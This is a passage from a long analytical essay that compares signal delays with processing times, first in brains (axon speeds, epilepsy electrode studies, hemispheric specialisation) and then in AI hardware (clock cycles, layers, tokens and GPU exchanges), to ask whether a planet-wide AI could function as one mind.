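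On their account, the brain copes with slow signals by treating the time at which something happened as part of the information. They compare this to the British Empire before the telegraph. A commander in Calcutta hears about the Battle of New Orleans, fought in January 1815, before he hears of the peace treaty signed in Belgium two weeks earlier. Because the letters are dated, he can still work out that the treaty came first. Distributed computers use timestamps in much the same way. But dating the letters could not have prevented the battle, because news of the treaty had not yet reached the soldiers in New Orleans. A vast mind would likewise be unable to act on signals that had not yet arrived.

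Dennett and Kinsbourne estimate that slow signals spread the brain's processing of an event over up to several hundred milliseconds. They remark that the spread would be negligible if brains worked at close to the speed of light, as computers do. That is true of a computer the size of a brain, but in a planet-wide machine signals take 100 milliseconds to reach the far side, which is within the range they describe for people. On their view, a machine that size that thought at a human pace would have no more trouble being one mind than a brain does. In a faster machine, more drafts would be in progress at once as signals took longer relative to its thinking, but there would be no particular size at which it stopped being one mind.

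A mind that failed the test of unity might still be conscious in some other way. In *AI and Consciousness* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel lists unity among ten features that may or may not be essential to consciousness. Everything people experience at one moment may seem to them to belong together, but they can report only the experiences they notice and remember, and they might quickly forget disunified ones. He compares concluding from these reports that human experience is always unified to deciding that everyone is a freemason after meeting the regulars at a masonic lodge. Even if human experience is always unified, he argues, it would not follow that the experience of lizards or AI systems must be.

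## How long signals take in real brains and how fast neurons work

Sandberg's size limit depends partly on the assumption that the human brain has a delay ratio of about 1. If the ratio is 10 or 100, a machine with the same tick could be 10 or 100 times wider than he calculated.

### Sandberg's inputs

For his 1999 estimate, Sandberg assumed a signal speed of 100 metres per second and a tick of 1 millisecond. More typical axons are slower, which would raise the ratio of signal delay to tick length. A longer tick would lower it, so the two assumptions bias the result in opposite directions.

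Sandberg's later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, starts from signal delays, which it puts between a few milliseconds and 100 milliseconds. It uses a tick of 10 milliseconds because typical neurons fire at most about 100 times a second. The ratio of delay to tick is 10 for the longest delay. For a delay of 3 milliseconds it is 0.3, which Sandberg rounds down to 0.1.

The table shows how the ratio for a distance of 0.1 metres depends on the two uncertain inputs.

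| Conduction velocity | One-way delay | Ratio with a 1 ms tick | Ratio with a 10 ms tick | Ratio with a 100 ms tick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m/s | 1 ms | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10 m/s | 10 ms | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 m/s | 100 ms | 100 | 10 | 1 |

The ratio is 1 whenever the tick is as long as the delay, so very different assumptions can give the same ratio. For example, axons 100 times slower than Sandberg's still give a ratio of 1 if the tick is also 100 times longer. The values in the table range from 0.01 to 100. Narrowing that range requires knowing how fast typical axons conduct signals and deciding what counts as a neuron's basic step.

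### How fast axons conduct

Speeds of 100 metres per second are rare inside the brain. As a rule of thumb, a myelinated fibre conducts at about 6 metres per second for each micron of its width, so a fibre would have to be about 17 microns wide to reach 100 metres per second. Fibres that thick mostly run to and from the muscles. In *The corpus callosum in primates*, Phillips, Stimpson and colleagues (2015) used an electron microscope to measure axons in the corpus callosum of 14 primate species, including humans. In every species, most of the axons were less than 1 micron wide. At 6 metres per second, the speed the rule gives for a 1-micron fibre, a signal takes about 17 milliseconds to cover 10 centimetres.

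Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick use similar speeds in *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain*, with about 10 metres per second for the small myelinated axons of the white matter, the tissue that holds most of the brain's long-distance wiring, and 1 metre per second for axons without myelin. They conclude that a signal crosses the brain in 10 to 20 milliseconds, which they describe as comparable with the width of a nerve pulse. The ratio of delay to pulse width would then be 1 or 2, but this requires a pulse about 10 milliseconds wide, as their figure of 100 bits per second also implies. A spike lasts only 1–2 milliseconds, so the same delays would give a ratio between 5 and 20 if the spike is the tick.

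Signals travel even more slowly on the unmyelinated axons that link neighbouring neurons within the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. *Decodable Spectral Structure of Input Noise in a Layered Cortical Spiking Network*, which describes a simulated patch of mouse cortex, uses a speed of 0.3 metres per second. Distances in the patch are so short that delays still average just 0.8 milliseconds, including 0.5 milliseconds to cross a synapse. If a whole brain were wired with such axons, a signal would take a third of a second to travel 10 centimetres.

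Electrode recordings can overestimate typical signal speeds because they tend to pick up the fastest axons, according to *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*. The paper adds that axons linking the same two distant regions can differ considerably in speed, as researchers have found in cats, monkeys and rabbits. Giving a single delay between two regions is therefore a simplification, since the first signals may arrive well before the rest.

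### Delays between areas of the human cortex

The largest set of delay estimates from inside living human brains comes from people with epilepsy. Before an operation, doctors may implant thin electrodes deep in the brain to find where the seizures start. They send brief pulses of current through some electrodes and record the response at the others. In *A brain atlas of axonal and synaptic delays*, Lemaréchal, Jedynak and colleagues (2022) analysed 774,445 of these responses from 780 patients.

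A pulse typically lasted 1 millisecond, and the doctors repeated it up to 40 times, usually once a second. Electrodes elsewhere in the brain recorded a sharp early wave and then a slower one. Lemaréchal and colleagues used only the early wave, and only if it peaked within 80 milliseconds, because they assumed it had travelled directly from one area to the other. The time to the peak includes both the travel time and the time the cells at both ends take to respond. To separate the two, the researchers fitted a mathematical model of two connected patches of cortex to each response. They adjusted the travel time, the speed of the synapses and the strength of the connection to make the model match the wave, and kept the 78% of responses that it reproduced well.

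In patients over 15, the median delay along the axons was 10.2 milliseconds and the median distance was 42.9 millimetres. 16% of the delays were longer than 20 milliseconds. The median speed was 3.9 metres per second, about a twenty-fifth of Sandberg's 1999 figure. Signals took under 1 millisecond to travel within a small area and up to 5 milliseconds to reach the area next to it. From one part of the left frontal lobe, they took 17 milliseconds to reach the left parietal lobe, towards the back of the head, and 26 milliseconds to reach part of the right frontal lobe. At 3.9 metres per second, a signal would take 26 milliseconds to travel 10 centimetres.

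The estimates have several weaknesses:

- All the patients had epilepsy severe enough for surgery. The researchers reduced this problem by discarding the 20% of electrode contacts with the most abnormal spikes.
- A late peak could result from a long journey or from slow synapses, so the division between the two depends on the model.
- The researchers had to fill in the recording for the first 6 milliseconds after each pulse, when the current swamps the signal, which makes the shortest delays the least certain.
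- Excluding responses that peaked after 80 milliseconds probably removed some of the slowest connections.
- The distances came from brain scans of 79 healthy adults, not from the patients.

Children's axons are still gaining myelin, so signals should travel more slowly in younger patients. The results match this expectation, which is a useful check on them. In patients under 15, the median speed was 3.1 metres per second, and the median delay was slightly longer, at 11.0 milliseconds, even though the distances were shorter.

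Some of the brain's longer routes also seem to have faster fibres. *Whole-Brain Propagation Delays in Multiple Sclerosis, a Combined Tractography-Magnetoencephalography Study* reports delays estimated from outside the skull by combining magnetic recordings of brain activity with scans that trace the fibre bundles. The delays varied much less than they would if signals moved at the same speed along every bundle. In the epilepsy patients, the insula, a region folded deep inside each hemisphere, exchanged signals with almost all the areas on its own side in under 10 milliseconds, whatever their distance.

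### How long a neuron's step takes

A neuron takes more than a millisecond to complete each piece of processing, because its membrane time constant is 10–30 milliseconds and its synapses also take time. Lemaréchal and colleagues estimated a median time constant of 5.8 milliseconds for excitatory synapses, which make the receiving cell more likely to fire, and 7.3 milliseconds for inhibitory ones, which make it less likely to fire.

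The duration of a spike is a reasonable clock tick for circuits that depend on the exact timing of single spikes. For example, people locate sounds partly from differences of less than a millisecond in when a sound reaches each ear. But small groups of cells in the brainstem make that comparison, near where the signals from the two ears first meet, so the signals don't have to cross the cortex first.

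Whole areas of cortex often work on much longer timescales than single neurons. One measure is the intrinsic timescale, which is how long a neuron that is firing more than usual tends to keep doing so. In 2014, John Murray and colleagues reported that this was under 100 milliseconds in areas of the monkey cortex that handle touch and vision, and around 300 milliseconds in parts of the frontal lobe. In the human data, synapses were also fastest in areas that handle movement and the senses and slower in frontal and parietal areas. But synaptic time constants of a few milliseconds are too short to explain timescales of hundreds of milliseconds. The slower areas probably hold information by passing activity around loops of neurons.

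The next table compares the human delays with three possible ticks, using 20 milliseconds for the membrane time constant and 200 milliseconds for the intrinsic timescale of an area.

| Connection | One-way delay | Ratio with the spike (1 ms) | Ratio with the membrane time constant (20 ms) | Ratio with the area's timescale (200 ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median between cortical areas | 10.2 ms | 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
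| Left frontal to left parietal | 17 ms | 17 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Left frontal to right frontal | 26 ms | 26 | 1.3 | 0.13 |

The membrane time constant seems the fairest tick to compare with the signal delay between two neurons, because it describes how long the receiving cell spends combining its inputs. Dividing the 26-millisecond delay by time constants of 10 to 30 milliseconds gives ratios between 0.9 and 2.6. Sandberg's 1999 estimate of about 1 therefore holds up, although he assumed a delay about 26 times too short and a tick 10 to 30 times too short.

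The ratio is a rough estimate. It rises to about 5 if heavy input shortens the membrane time constant to 5 milliseconds. It would be above 20 if the timing of individual spikes carried most of the information, and near 0.1 for the slow areas at the front of the brain. Sandberg's range of 0.1 to 10 covers all but the spike-timing case.

The responses to the electrical pulses provide a check that doesn't require choosing a tick. The median time from the pulse to the peak of the response was 37.0 milliseconds. Travel along the axon took about 10 milliseconds, and the response of the cells at either end took the other 27 or so, though subtracting one median from another is only approximate. For a typical connection between cortical areas, then, processing takes two or three times as long as travel.

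### How delays grow with brain size

If axons conducted at the same speed in every species, the time a signal takes to cross a brain would grow in proportion to the brain's width. A brain with eight times the volume is twice as wide, so its delays would double.

Phillips and colleagues used the axon widths they measured to estimate how long signals take to cross between the hemispheres in primates. Across species, the estimates ranged from 11 to 38 milliseconds for axons of median width and from 3 to 9 milliseconds for thick axons, at the 95th percentile. They concluded that thicker axons only partly compensate for the greater distances in larger brains. The following month, they published *Correction to ‘The corpus callosum in primates’* (2015).

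The corrected figures, which cover 15 individual animals, are the ones Bennett reanalysed in *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness*. Brain mass in the sample varies 148-fold, while the delay varies 3.36-fold for axons of median width and 3.12-fold for thick ones. (The original abstract gives a 97-fold range of brain mass.)

A 148-fold difference in mass corresponds to a 5.3-fold difference in width, so delays would vary about 5.3-fold if signal speed were constant. Signals in the largest brains must therefore travel roughly 1.6 or 1.7 times as fast as in the smallest. In Bennett's fitted curves, delay likewise grows more slowly than it would at constant speed. It grows as brain mass to the power 0.224 for axons of median width and 0.197 for thick ones, compared with about 0.333 at constant speed. A brain ten times heavier would have delays about 1.6 times as long, rather than 2.2 times.

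This is fairly good evidence that evolution limits delays with thicker fibres but doesn't hold them constant. The estimated range for the exponent is 0.168 to 0.283 for axons of median width and 0.116 to 0.289 for thick ones. Both ranges exclude 0.333 and also zero, at which delay would not grow at all. The true uncertainty is larger than these ranges because Bennett did not correct for the species' shared ancestry. The delays are also calculated from axon sizes instead of timed directly.

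According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, doubling an axon's width doubles the energy it uses but speeds up its impulses by only about 40%. This matches unmyelinated axons, whose speed grows with the square root of their width. The speed of myelinated axons grows roughly in proportion to width, so they gain more from the same widening, but they still need four times the cross-section to go twice as fast. Jan Karbowski, a computational neuroscientist, told the magazine that if the corpus callosum grew fast enough to keep both the number of connections and the delay constant, it would push the hemispheres so far apart that any gain in performance would disappear.

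Cochrane and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a rough calculation. If every axon became thick enough to conduct twice as fast, the brain would quadruple in volume and become about 1.6 times as wide, so signals would cross it only about 25% faster. Extra blood vessels would cut the gain to around 15%. The calculation leaves out the longer axons that a wider brain would need. They infer that the human brain is at or near the limit for a brain made of neurons, with a maximum useful diameter of 10 to 20 centimetres. That conclusion is much stronger than the calculation can support, because it assumes that a brain has to compare each input with everything it remembers.

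Brains can also keep delays short by packing neurons closely. Jon Kaas and colleagues found that most cortical neurons in primates barely grow as the brain gets larger, whereas those of most other mammals do. Scientific American reports that a rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms. That brain would be about three times as wide as a human one, so signals travelling at the same speed would take about three times as long to cross it. But neurons can't shrink much further. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at the University of Cambridge, and colleagues calculated that axons thinner than about 150 to 200 nanometres would fire constantly, because the random opening of a single ion channel could set off a spike.

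Some parts of the brain also get more of the extra speed than others. *Evolution amplified processing with temporally dispersed slow neuronal connectivity in primates* reports that in monkeys, chimpanzees and humans, the callosal axons linking areas for movement, touch and vision are relatively thick, while those linking prefrontal areas or parietal areas are thinner. Axons are slightly thicker in chimpanzees than in macaques but no thicker in humans than in chimpanzees. Since a human brain has about three times the mass of a chimpanzee's, signals between its hemispheres should take about 40% longer.

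Slow axons might be useful. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* accepts that thin axons save space but suggests that long conduction times may be more than "a necessary evil". If a signal reaches an area by both fast and slow routes, its arrival is spread over tens of milliseconds, which could help the area recognise patterns that unfold over time. This idea is reasonable but harder to test than the claim that thin axons save space.

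The comparison between species also indicates that Sandberg's limit of 1 is not a sharp threshold. If the membrane time constant is about 20 milliseconds in all primates, the ratio for axons of median width runs from about 0.6 in the quickest case to 1.9 in the slowest. Primates with larger brains tend to have higher ratios, but nothing suggests that these animals have less unified minds than small monkeys. An elephant's brain is larger still, and Scientific American states that signals take more than 100 times as long to cross it as to cross a honeybee's. The elephant may react more slowly as a result, but it is intelligent and shows no sign of a divided mind. However, brains provide no examples of ratios anywhere near the thousands or millions found in large computers.

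### Ringo's conjecture about the two hemispheres

In *Time is of the essence* (1994), Ringo and colleagues proposed that signal delay explains why the two halves of the human brain do different jobs. They estimated that a signal takes over 25 milliseconds to travel one way between the temporal lobes, at the sides of the head, on a myelinated fibre of average size, so a round trip takes over 50 milliseconds. If a task needed ten successive exchanges between the hemispheres, signal delay would add at least half a second, compared with a tenth of a second between neighbouring areas 5 milliseconds apart. Ringo and colleagues conjectured that evolution therefore favoured brains that did detailed, time-critical work within one hemisphere.

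Language fits this account well. In most people, it depends mainly on the left hemisphere, especially Broca's area near the front and Wernicke's area further back. In the epilepsy patients, signals took about 5.1 milliseconds from the region that includes Broca's area to the one that includes Wernicke's, and about 6.2 milliseconds in the other direction. The round trip of about 11 milliseconds is less than a quarter of the round trip Ringo and colleagues estimated between the hemispheres. This shows that keeping language on one side saves time, but not that language is on one side for that reason.

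If the conjecture is right, larger brains should be more asymmetrical because their delays are longer. Ocklenburg, El Basbasse and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Hemispheric asymmetries and brain size in mammals*, using published data on animals' hand or paw preferences. They had brain masses for 28 species and neuron counts for 17, and registered their predictions before collecting the data. They expected species with larger brains or more neurons to have fewer individuals without a preference and more left-handed and right-handed ones.

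Only two of the six predictions held, both about right-handedness. Species with larger brains had more right-handed individuals, as predicted, but fewer left-handed ones, where the researchers had expected more. The proportion of animals with no preference, about 30% on average, was not significantly linked to brain size. This result is the most damaging to the conjecture, which predicts that strong preferences become more common as brains grow but not which side they favour. Brain mass and neuron number were also almost perfectly correlated, so the six tests provided little more evidence than three would have.

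The shift to the right may be due in large part to humans, who have by far the heaviest brains in the sample and are about 90% right-handed. Ocklenburg and colleagues suggest that social life may also matter, because animals that have to coordinate with each other benefit from favouring the same side.

The study tested only hand preference, which is one kind of asymmetry. The conjecture is about demanding computations that would suffer from a delay, and reaching for food with one paw may not be one of them. Primates made up much of the sample, and several species were marsupials, which have no corpus callosum and connect their hemispheres by another route. The study is good evidence against a simple rule that bigger brains are more lopsided, but weaker evidence against the idea that delay pushes particular skills into one hemisphere. *Imaging evolution of the primate brain*, a review, notes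 that nobody has yet comprehensively studied how functions divide between the hemispheres across primates.

Hopkins and Rilling (2000) tested the theory that the hemispheres specialise as the connections between them become relatively fewer. In *A comparative MRI study*, they scanned 45 primates, including 17 great apes and 6 humans, and compared the size of the corpus callosum, which connects the hemispheres, with brain volume and cortical surface area. According to *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size*, which reviews their results, the degree of anatomical asymmetry was significantly related to the relative size of the callosum.

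That theory differs from Ringo's because a relatively small callosum limits bandwidth, while a longer one adds delay. Large brains have both problems, so a link between brain size and specialisation cannot show which one is responsible. Ringo and colleagues considered tasks that strain the callosum's capacity as well as tasks that need quick answers. Researchers would have to compare brains with similar numbers of callosal fibres but different conduction speeds to separate the two effects.

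### Few connections are long

The human corpus callosum has roughly 200 million fibres, and the cortex has about 16 billion neurons. Even if every fibre came from a different neuron, only about one neuron in 80 would send a signal directly to the other hemisphere.

Long connections also become scarcer as brains grow. *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size* reports that the number of callosal fibres relative to brain size or to the number of cortical cells falls as brain mass rises among rats, rabbits, cats, dogs, cows, horses and humans. It also cites calculations that a smaller proportion of cortical neurons connect through the white matter in larger primate brains. *Corpus Callosum Size*, which summarises scans of 11 species of monkeys and apes, including humans, reports that humans have the smallest callosum relative to cortical surface area.

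The number of possible connections rises much faster than the number of neurons. A cow has about 100 times as many neurons as a mouse. For each of the cow's neurons to link to the same proportion of the others, it would need 100 times as many connections, and the whole brain would need 10,000 times as many. Mark Changizi, a theoretical neurobiologist, told Scientific American that brains avoid this by grouping neurons with similar functions into densely connected modules, with far fewer links between modules. He sees the larger number of specialised areas in big brains as a result of this problem, not a sign of greater intelligence.

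A modular brain of this kind resembles the hierarchy that Sandberg proposed for very large minds. Its structure suggests that a large brain relies more on local processing, which reduces the time its parts spend waiting for distant ones. But the wiring would probably look much the same if delay did not matter, because long axons also take up space and use energy. Communication accounts for about 80% of the energy the human cortex consumes, according to Scientific American. The anatomy shows that a brain can work well with few long connections, but not that evolution removed them because signals were slow.

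The few long connections that remain seem to matter a great deal. *Efficient communication dynamics on macro-connectome, and the propagation speed*, an analysis of the macaque cortex, concludes that shorter paths save wiring but that the brain needs some long ones to integrate information. Scientific American describes two studies from 2009 that support this in people. In one, Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues used brain scans to estimate how many intermediate areas signals pass through between regions. People whose signals passed through fewer areas tended to have higher IQs. In the other, Edward Bullmore and colleagues estimated how quickly brain areas communicated in 29 people, and those with the fastest and most direct communication had the best working memory.

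Both findings are correlations, and 29 people is a small sample, but fewer stops would certainly save time. If the response to a pulse typically takes 37 milliseconds to peak and the signal spends only 10 of those travelling along the axon, each intermediate area could add more delay through its own processing than through the extra distance. A direct fibre across the brain can therefore be faster than a chain of short ones even when its axon is no thicker. A brain that had only local connections would save energy and space, but signals between distant areas would have to pass through many stops, so the whole brain would respond more slowly to what any one part detected.

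## Which processing time to use for an AI system

Sandberg's delay ratio of about 3 for the Internet of 1999 appears to use a processing time of about 1 millisecond, the same as a neuron's, judging by his other numbers. His ratio for a microprocessor, between 0.001 and 0.01, only makes sense if the processing time is a matter of nanoseconds, but using nanoseconds for the Internet would put its ratio in the millions.

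A neuron's tick could be a reasonable choice for a network whose users are people, since it compares the delay with the pace of the brains at each end. But it doesn't show how much work the computers do while a signal travels. The choice is even harder for AI systems, because at least six processes could count as their basic step, and the longest takes about ten billion times as long as the shortest.

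### Six possible ticks

The clock cycle is the shortest of the possible processing times. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives a clock speed of 1.70 GHz for Jalapeño, an AI chip that OpenAI developed with Broadcom. Each cycle therefore lasts 0.59 nanoseconds, close to the 0.5 nanoseconds of a 2 GHz chip.

The next candidates come from the structure of a language model, which passes each token through a stack of layers in order. Each layer multiplies its input by matrices, which are large tables of numbers learned in training. In *Inference economics of language models*, Erdil (2025) counts four matrix multiplications per layer that must run one after another in the standard design. One prepares the inputs for attention, the process that relates a token to earlier ones, and another processes the result. The other two make up the feedforward block, which works on each token separately.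 Some models run the attention and feedforward parts side by side, which cuts the number of sequential steps from four to two.

A large model runs on many GPUs, the processors that do most AI work. Each GPU computes part of every multiplication, and the GPUs then add up their partial results in an exchange called an all-reduce. Erdil's simplest estimate of the time per token is

L × n × 2h × (√N − 1) + M / (N × B)

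L is the number of layers, n is the number of matrix multiplications in each layer that must run in sequence, and h is the delay of one hop between neighbouring GPUs, which Erdil takes to be about 1 microsecond. N is the number of GPUs, M is the model's size in bytes, and B is how fast one GPU can read its memory. The first part of the formula is the time spent waiting for signals, and the second is the time spent reading the model. The first part contains a square root because engineers split each matrix by rows and columns, so only about √N GPUs take part in each sum. Their partial results travel around a ring twice, once to add them up and once to share the total.

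For Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers in its matrices), the formula gives a maximum of 234 tokens per second on 26 GPUs, or 4.3 milliseconds per token. The model has 80 layers, so each layer takes about 53 microseconds and each matrix multiplication about 13. Signals between GPUs account for roughly 60% of that time. The fastest commercial service on Nvidia GPUs reached about 150 tokens per second, so the real durations were about 1.5 times as long.

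More specialised hardware is much faster. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* describes HC1, a demonstration chip with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wired permanently into its circuits. Its maker, Taalas, claims over 17,000 tokens per second for each user. The model has 32 layers, so at that speed each layer would take about 1.8 microseconds.

The time per token also varies widely. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the standard speed. This implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second, so a token takes about 19 milliseconds on the standard service and 1.3 milliseconds on the faster one.

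An agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as writing code and then testing it. The length of an action depends on how much the model writes and how long its tools take. An action of 500 tokens would take about 9 seconds on the standard service and two-thirds of a second on the fast one, plus any tool time. Published figures tend to cover whole tasks. Amazon's Ergo model averaged 14.3 minutes per software task in Amazon's own tests, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo open-weight AI model and Trainium3SR chip*.

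In a training step, the system processes a batch of examples and then adjusts the model's parameters. The step's duration depends on the batch size and the number of chips, so engineers can partly choose it. The table uses 5 seconds as an illustration rather than a measurement. It uses the same distances and delays as the earlier comparison in clock cycles.

| Tick | Duration | Ratio across a data centre (1 km) | Ratio across a continent (4,000 km) | Ratio to the far side of the Earth (20,000 km) |
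|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock cycle at 2 GHz | 0.5 ns | 10,000 | 40 million | 200 million |
| Layer, Llama 3.1 8B on HC1 | 1.8 µs | 2.7 | 11,000 | 54,000 |
| Matrix multiplication, Llama 3 70B | 13 µs | 0.4 | 1,500 | 7,500 |
| Layer, Llama 3 70B | 53 µs | 0.09 | 370 | 1,900 |
| Token at 1,000 per second | 1 ms | 0.005 | 20 | 100 |
| Token at 100 per second | 10 ms | 0.0005 | 2 | 10 |
| Agent action, 500 tokens at 750 per second | 0.67 s | 0.0000075 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
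| Training step | 5 s | 0.000001 | 0.004 | 0.02 |

For a planet-wide system, the ratio of signal delay to processing time can be anything from 0.02 to 200 million, depending only on which processing time is used. The choice also determines whether the ratio for a data centre is above or below 1.

The data-centre column counts only the time light spends in the fibre, but the equipment often adds a longer delay. Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* puts the delay between chips in a 144-chip system at just under 10 microseconds, around a thousand times as long as light takes to cross a server rack. Adding that delay to a kilometre of fibre would raise the ratio for a matrix multiplication from 0.4 to about 1.1. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) coverage reports a delay of 350 nanoseconds between chips in Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX, a 256-chip rack designed to generate tokens quickly.

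### Steps of thought and components

A token is the shortest step that yields a result from the whole model. Everything the model has computed so far affects each token, and the model needs that token to finish the next one. A sequence of tokens, unlike a sequence of clock cycles, therefore looks something like a train of thought.

A layer looks more like a neuron's step than a clock cycle does. Each unit in a layer adds up many weighted inputs and puts the total through a simple function, roughly as a neuron combines its inputs before it fires. Bostrom argued that a brain can fit little more than a hundred sequential neural steps into a second, and Llama 3 70B has 80 layers. On this analogy, a token takes about as many steps as nearly a second of human thought. The analogy is loose, since a real neuron does more than a unit in a layer.

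Jalapeño performs up to 3.4 quadrillion low-precision operations per second, or 2 million per clock cycle. That is as much arithmetic as 1,000 neurons would do if each multiplied 1,000 inputs by their weights and added up the results. But the chip does these operations in parallel, so they don't make the step longer. The delay ratio depends on how many steps can happen one after another while a signal travels.

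The main objection to using the token is that a neuron's spike is also only a component, and most of what a brain does takes a great many spikes. Comparing a token with a spike sets the output of a whole system against the activity of one part, which makes the AI's ratio look too good. The comparison is fairer if both processing times come from the same level.

The next table does this for a planet-wide AI and for the 26-millisecond delay between the two frontal lobes in the epilepsy patients. It assumes that a person speaks 150 words a minute, or one word every 400 milliseconds.

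| Level | Brain's tick | Brain's ratio | AI's tick | Planet-wide AI's ratio | AI's ratio divided by the brain's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single component | Spike, 1 ms | 26 | Clock cycle, 0.5 ns | 200 million | 8 million |
| Combining inputs | Membrane time constant, 20 ms | 1.3 | Layer, 53 µs | 1,900 | 1,400 |
| Unit of language | Word, 400 ms | 0.07 | Token, 10 ms | 10 | 150 |

The planet-wide AI does worse at every level, by a factor of 150 to 8 million. It matches the brain only if the two ticks come from different levels, as in Sandberg's figure for the Internet, which implies a neuron's tick. The middle row seems the fairest, because both ticks are times for combining many inputs into one output. The bottom row is the least certain, because the time a word takes depends partly on the muscles that produce speech.

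The training step has no equally good counterpart in the brain. It changes the model's parameters, which running a trained model normally does not, so it is closer to learning than to thinking. Lasting changes in synapses take minutes or more. With a processing time of one minute, the brain's ratio is 0.0004, compared with 0.02 for the planet-wide training run.

A long enough tick also gives any system a low ratio. A training run split between the Earth and the Moon would have a ratio of 0.26 with 5-second steps, and a group of friends who write to each other once a month would have a ratio below 1 with a one-month tick. That doesn't make either of them a single mind. Unless the parts work independently for the whole of each tick, a low ratio doesn't show that they can act together. They could plausibly do that during an agent's action or a training step, but not during a token when the model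 runs on many GPUs, because the GPUs exchange data hundreds of times per token.

The clock cycle has the opposite problem, because distant chips rarely need each other's results on every cycle. In the Groq 3 LPX, a signal between chips takes about 700 cycles at 2 GHz, yet the chips stay in step because, according to Tom's Hardware, software plans all their work in advance, down to the cycle, and they all follow one virtual clock. The schedule fixes when each value will arrive, so a chip can do something else until then. A high ratio of signal delay to clock cycle therefore doesn't prevent coherence, in the sense of parts being in step, as long as nothing unexpected happens that the schedule would have to account for.

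### Why a running model stays in one place

If the processing time is that of one token at 100 tokens per second, the ratio of signal delay to processing time for the far side of the Earth is only 10. A model whose GPUs were spread across the planet would slow down far more than that. In Llama 3 70B, each token needs 4 matrix multiplications in each of 80 layers, so the GPUs must complete 320 exchanges in sequence. If each exchange took one trip to the far side of the Earth, a token would take at least 32 seconds, or 3,200 times the 10 milliseconds it takes at 100 tokens per second. The same exchanges would add 6.4 seconds across a continent and 1.6 milliseconds across a data centre.

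Erdil's formula implies that even moderate distances between GPUs slow a model considerably. If neighbouring GPUs were a kilometre apart, each hop would take 6 microseconds instead of 1. For Llama 3 70B, the best number of GPUs would then fall from 26 to about 8, and the maximum speed from 234 to about 80 tokens per second. With about 26 kilometres between neighbours, a single GPU would be fastest. The exact distances depend on simplifications in the formula. It assumes that signals pass around a ring, though other arrangements are faster for large numbers of GPUs, and it leaves out memory limits, though a model this size doesn't fit in the memory of one of the GPUs he considers. The more reliable results are that faster links raise the maximum speed more than faster memory does, and that for any given link, adding GPUs beyond some number makes the model slower.

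Engineers can reduce the number of exchanges by dividing the model between layers instead of within them. Cerebras (2026), which makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, serves GPT-5.6 Sol this way. Each wafer keeps several layers in its own memory and passes only the intermediate results to the next wafer.

If the two halves of a model were on opposite sides of the Earth, each token would need one trip from the first half to the second and one back, because the first layer can't start on the next token until the current one is finished. The round trip takes 200 milliseconds, so the model could generate no more than five tokens per second in each conversation. The processors could stay busy, since a machine that does 10 milliseconds of work per token could serve about 20 other conversations while it waits. These other conversations are the spare work in Valiant's model, but each conversation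 would still be slow.

Another method is for a small model to propose several tokens and a large model to check them all at once, so only the proposed tokens have to cross the link. Tom's Hardware lists this among the ways Nvidia combines its Groq chips with GPUs. If the large model were on the far side of the Earth and accepted 20 tokens on each round trip, the pair could produce 100 tokens per second. The small model would have to correctly predict the large model's next 20 tokens every time, which is realistic for predictable text but much less so for difficult reasoning, where the large model matters most.

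These methods weaken the case for using a matrix multiplication as the tick, since a model can be divided so that its parts exchange data much less often. They strengthen the case for using a token, but only for models divided between layers. GPUs that share a layer exchange so much data that engineers have good reason to keep them in one building, preferably in one rack.

### How faster inference raises the ratio

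Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. Faster inference shortens the tick but not the distances, so the ratio rises in proportion to inference speed. For the far side of the Earth, the ratio is the number of tokens per second divided by ten.

Several companies have released fast systems since the start of 2026. In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller coding model that produces over 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware, according to Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark*. In December, Amazon released Ergo, which produces more than 400 tokens per second on Amazon's ordinary Trainium3 chips, according to The Korea Times' *Amazon unveils new open-weight AI model, faster chip at annual conference* (2026). Mint reports that Ergo reaches up to 2,200 tokens per second on Trainium3SR, a newer system that can hold the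 whole model in the chips' own memory.

| System | Tokens per second | Time per token | Ratio to the far side of the Earth | Origin of the speed figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | about 54 | 19 ms | 5 | Inferred from the maker's figures |
| Ergo on Trainium3 | 400 | 2.5 ms | 40 | Maker |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | 750 | 1.3 ms | 75 | Maker |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | 1,000 | 1 ms | 100 | Maker |
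| Ergo on Trainium3SR | 2,200 | 0.45 ms | 220 | Maker |
| Gemma 4 31B on Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | 0.29 ms | 340 | Artificial Analysis |
| Llama 3.1 8B on HC1 | 17,000 | 0.06 ms | 1,700 | Maker |

The Gemma figure is the only one in the table from an outside tester, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The firm sent one request at a time to a private system, which gives the highest speed the hardware can reach but not the speed a customer would get from a busy service. Nvidia demonstrated 10,996 tokens per second on the same model, a figure it described as self-reported. The highest speeds also come from small models. Gemma has 31 billion parameters and Llama has 8 billion, while Ergo has 1.1 trillion and uses about 55 billion at a time.

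The shorter the processing time, the less a widely spread model gains from faster hardware. If GPT-5.6 Sol ran in two halves on opposite sides of the Earth, it would produce 4.6 tokens per second at the standard speed and 5.0 at the Ultrafast speed, a gain of less than 10% from hardware 14 times as fast. In a single data centre, the same hardware would make the model almost 14 times as fast.

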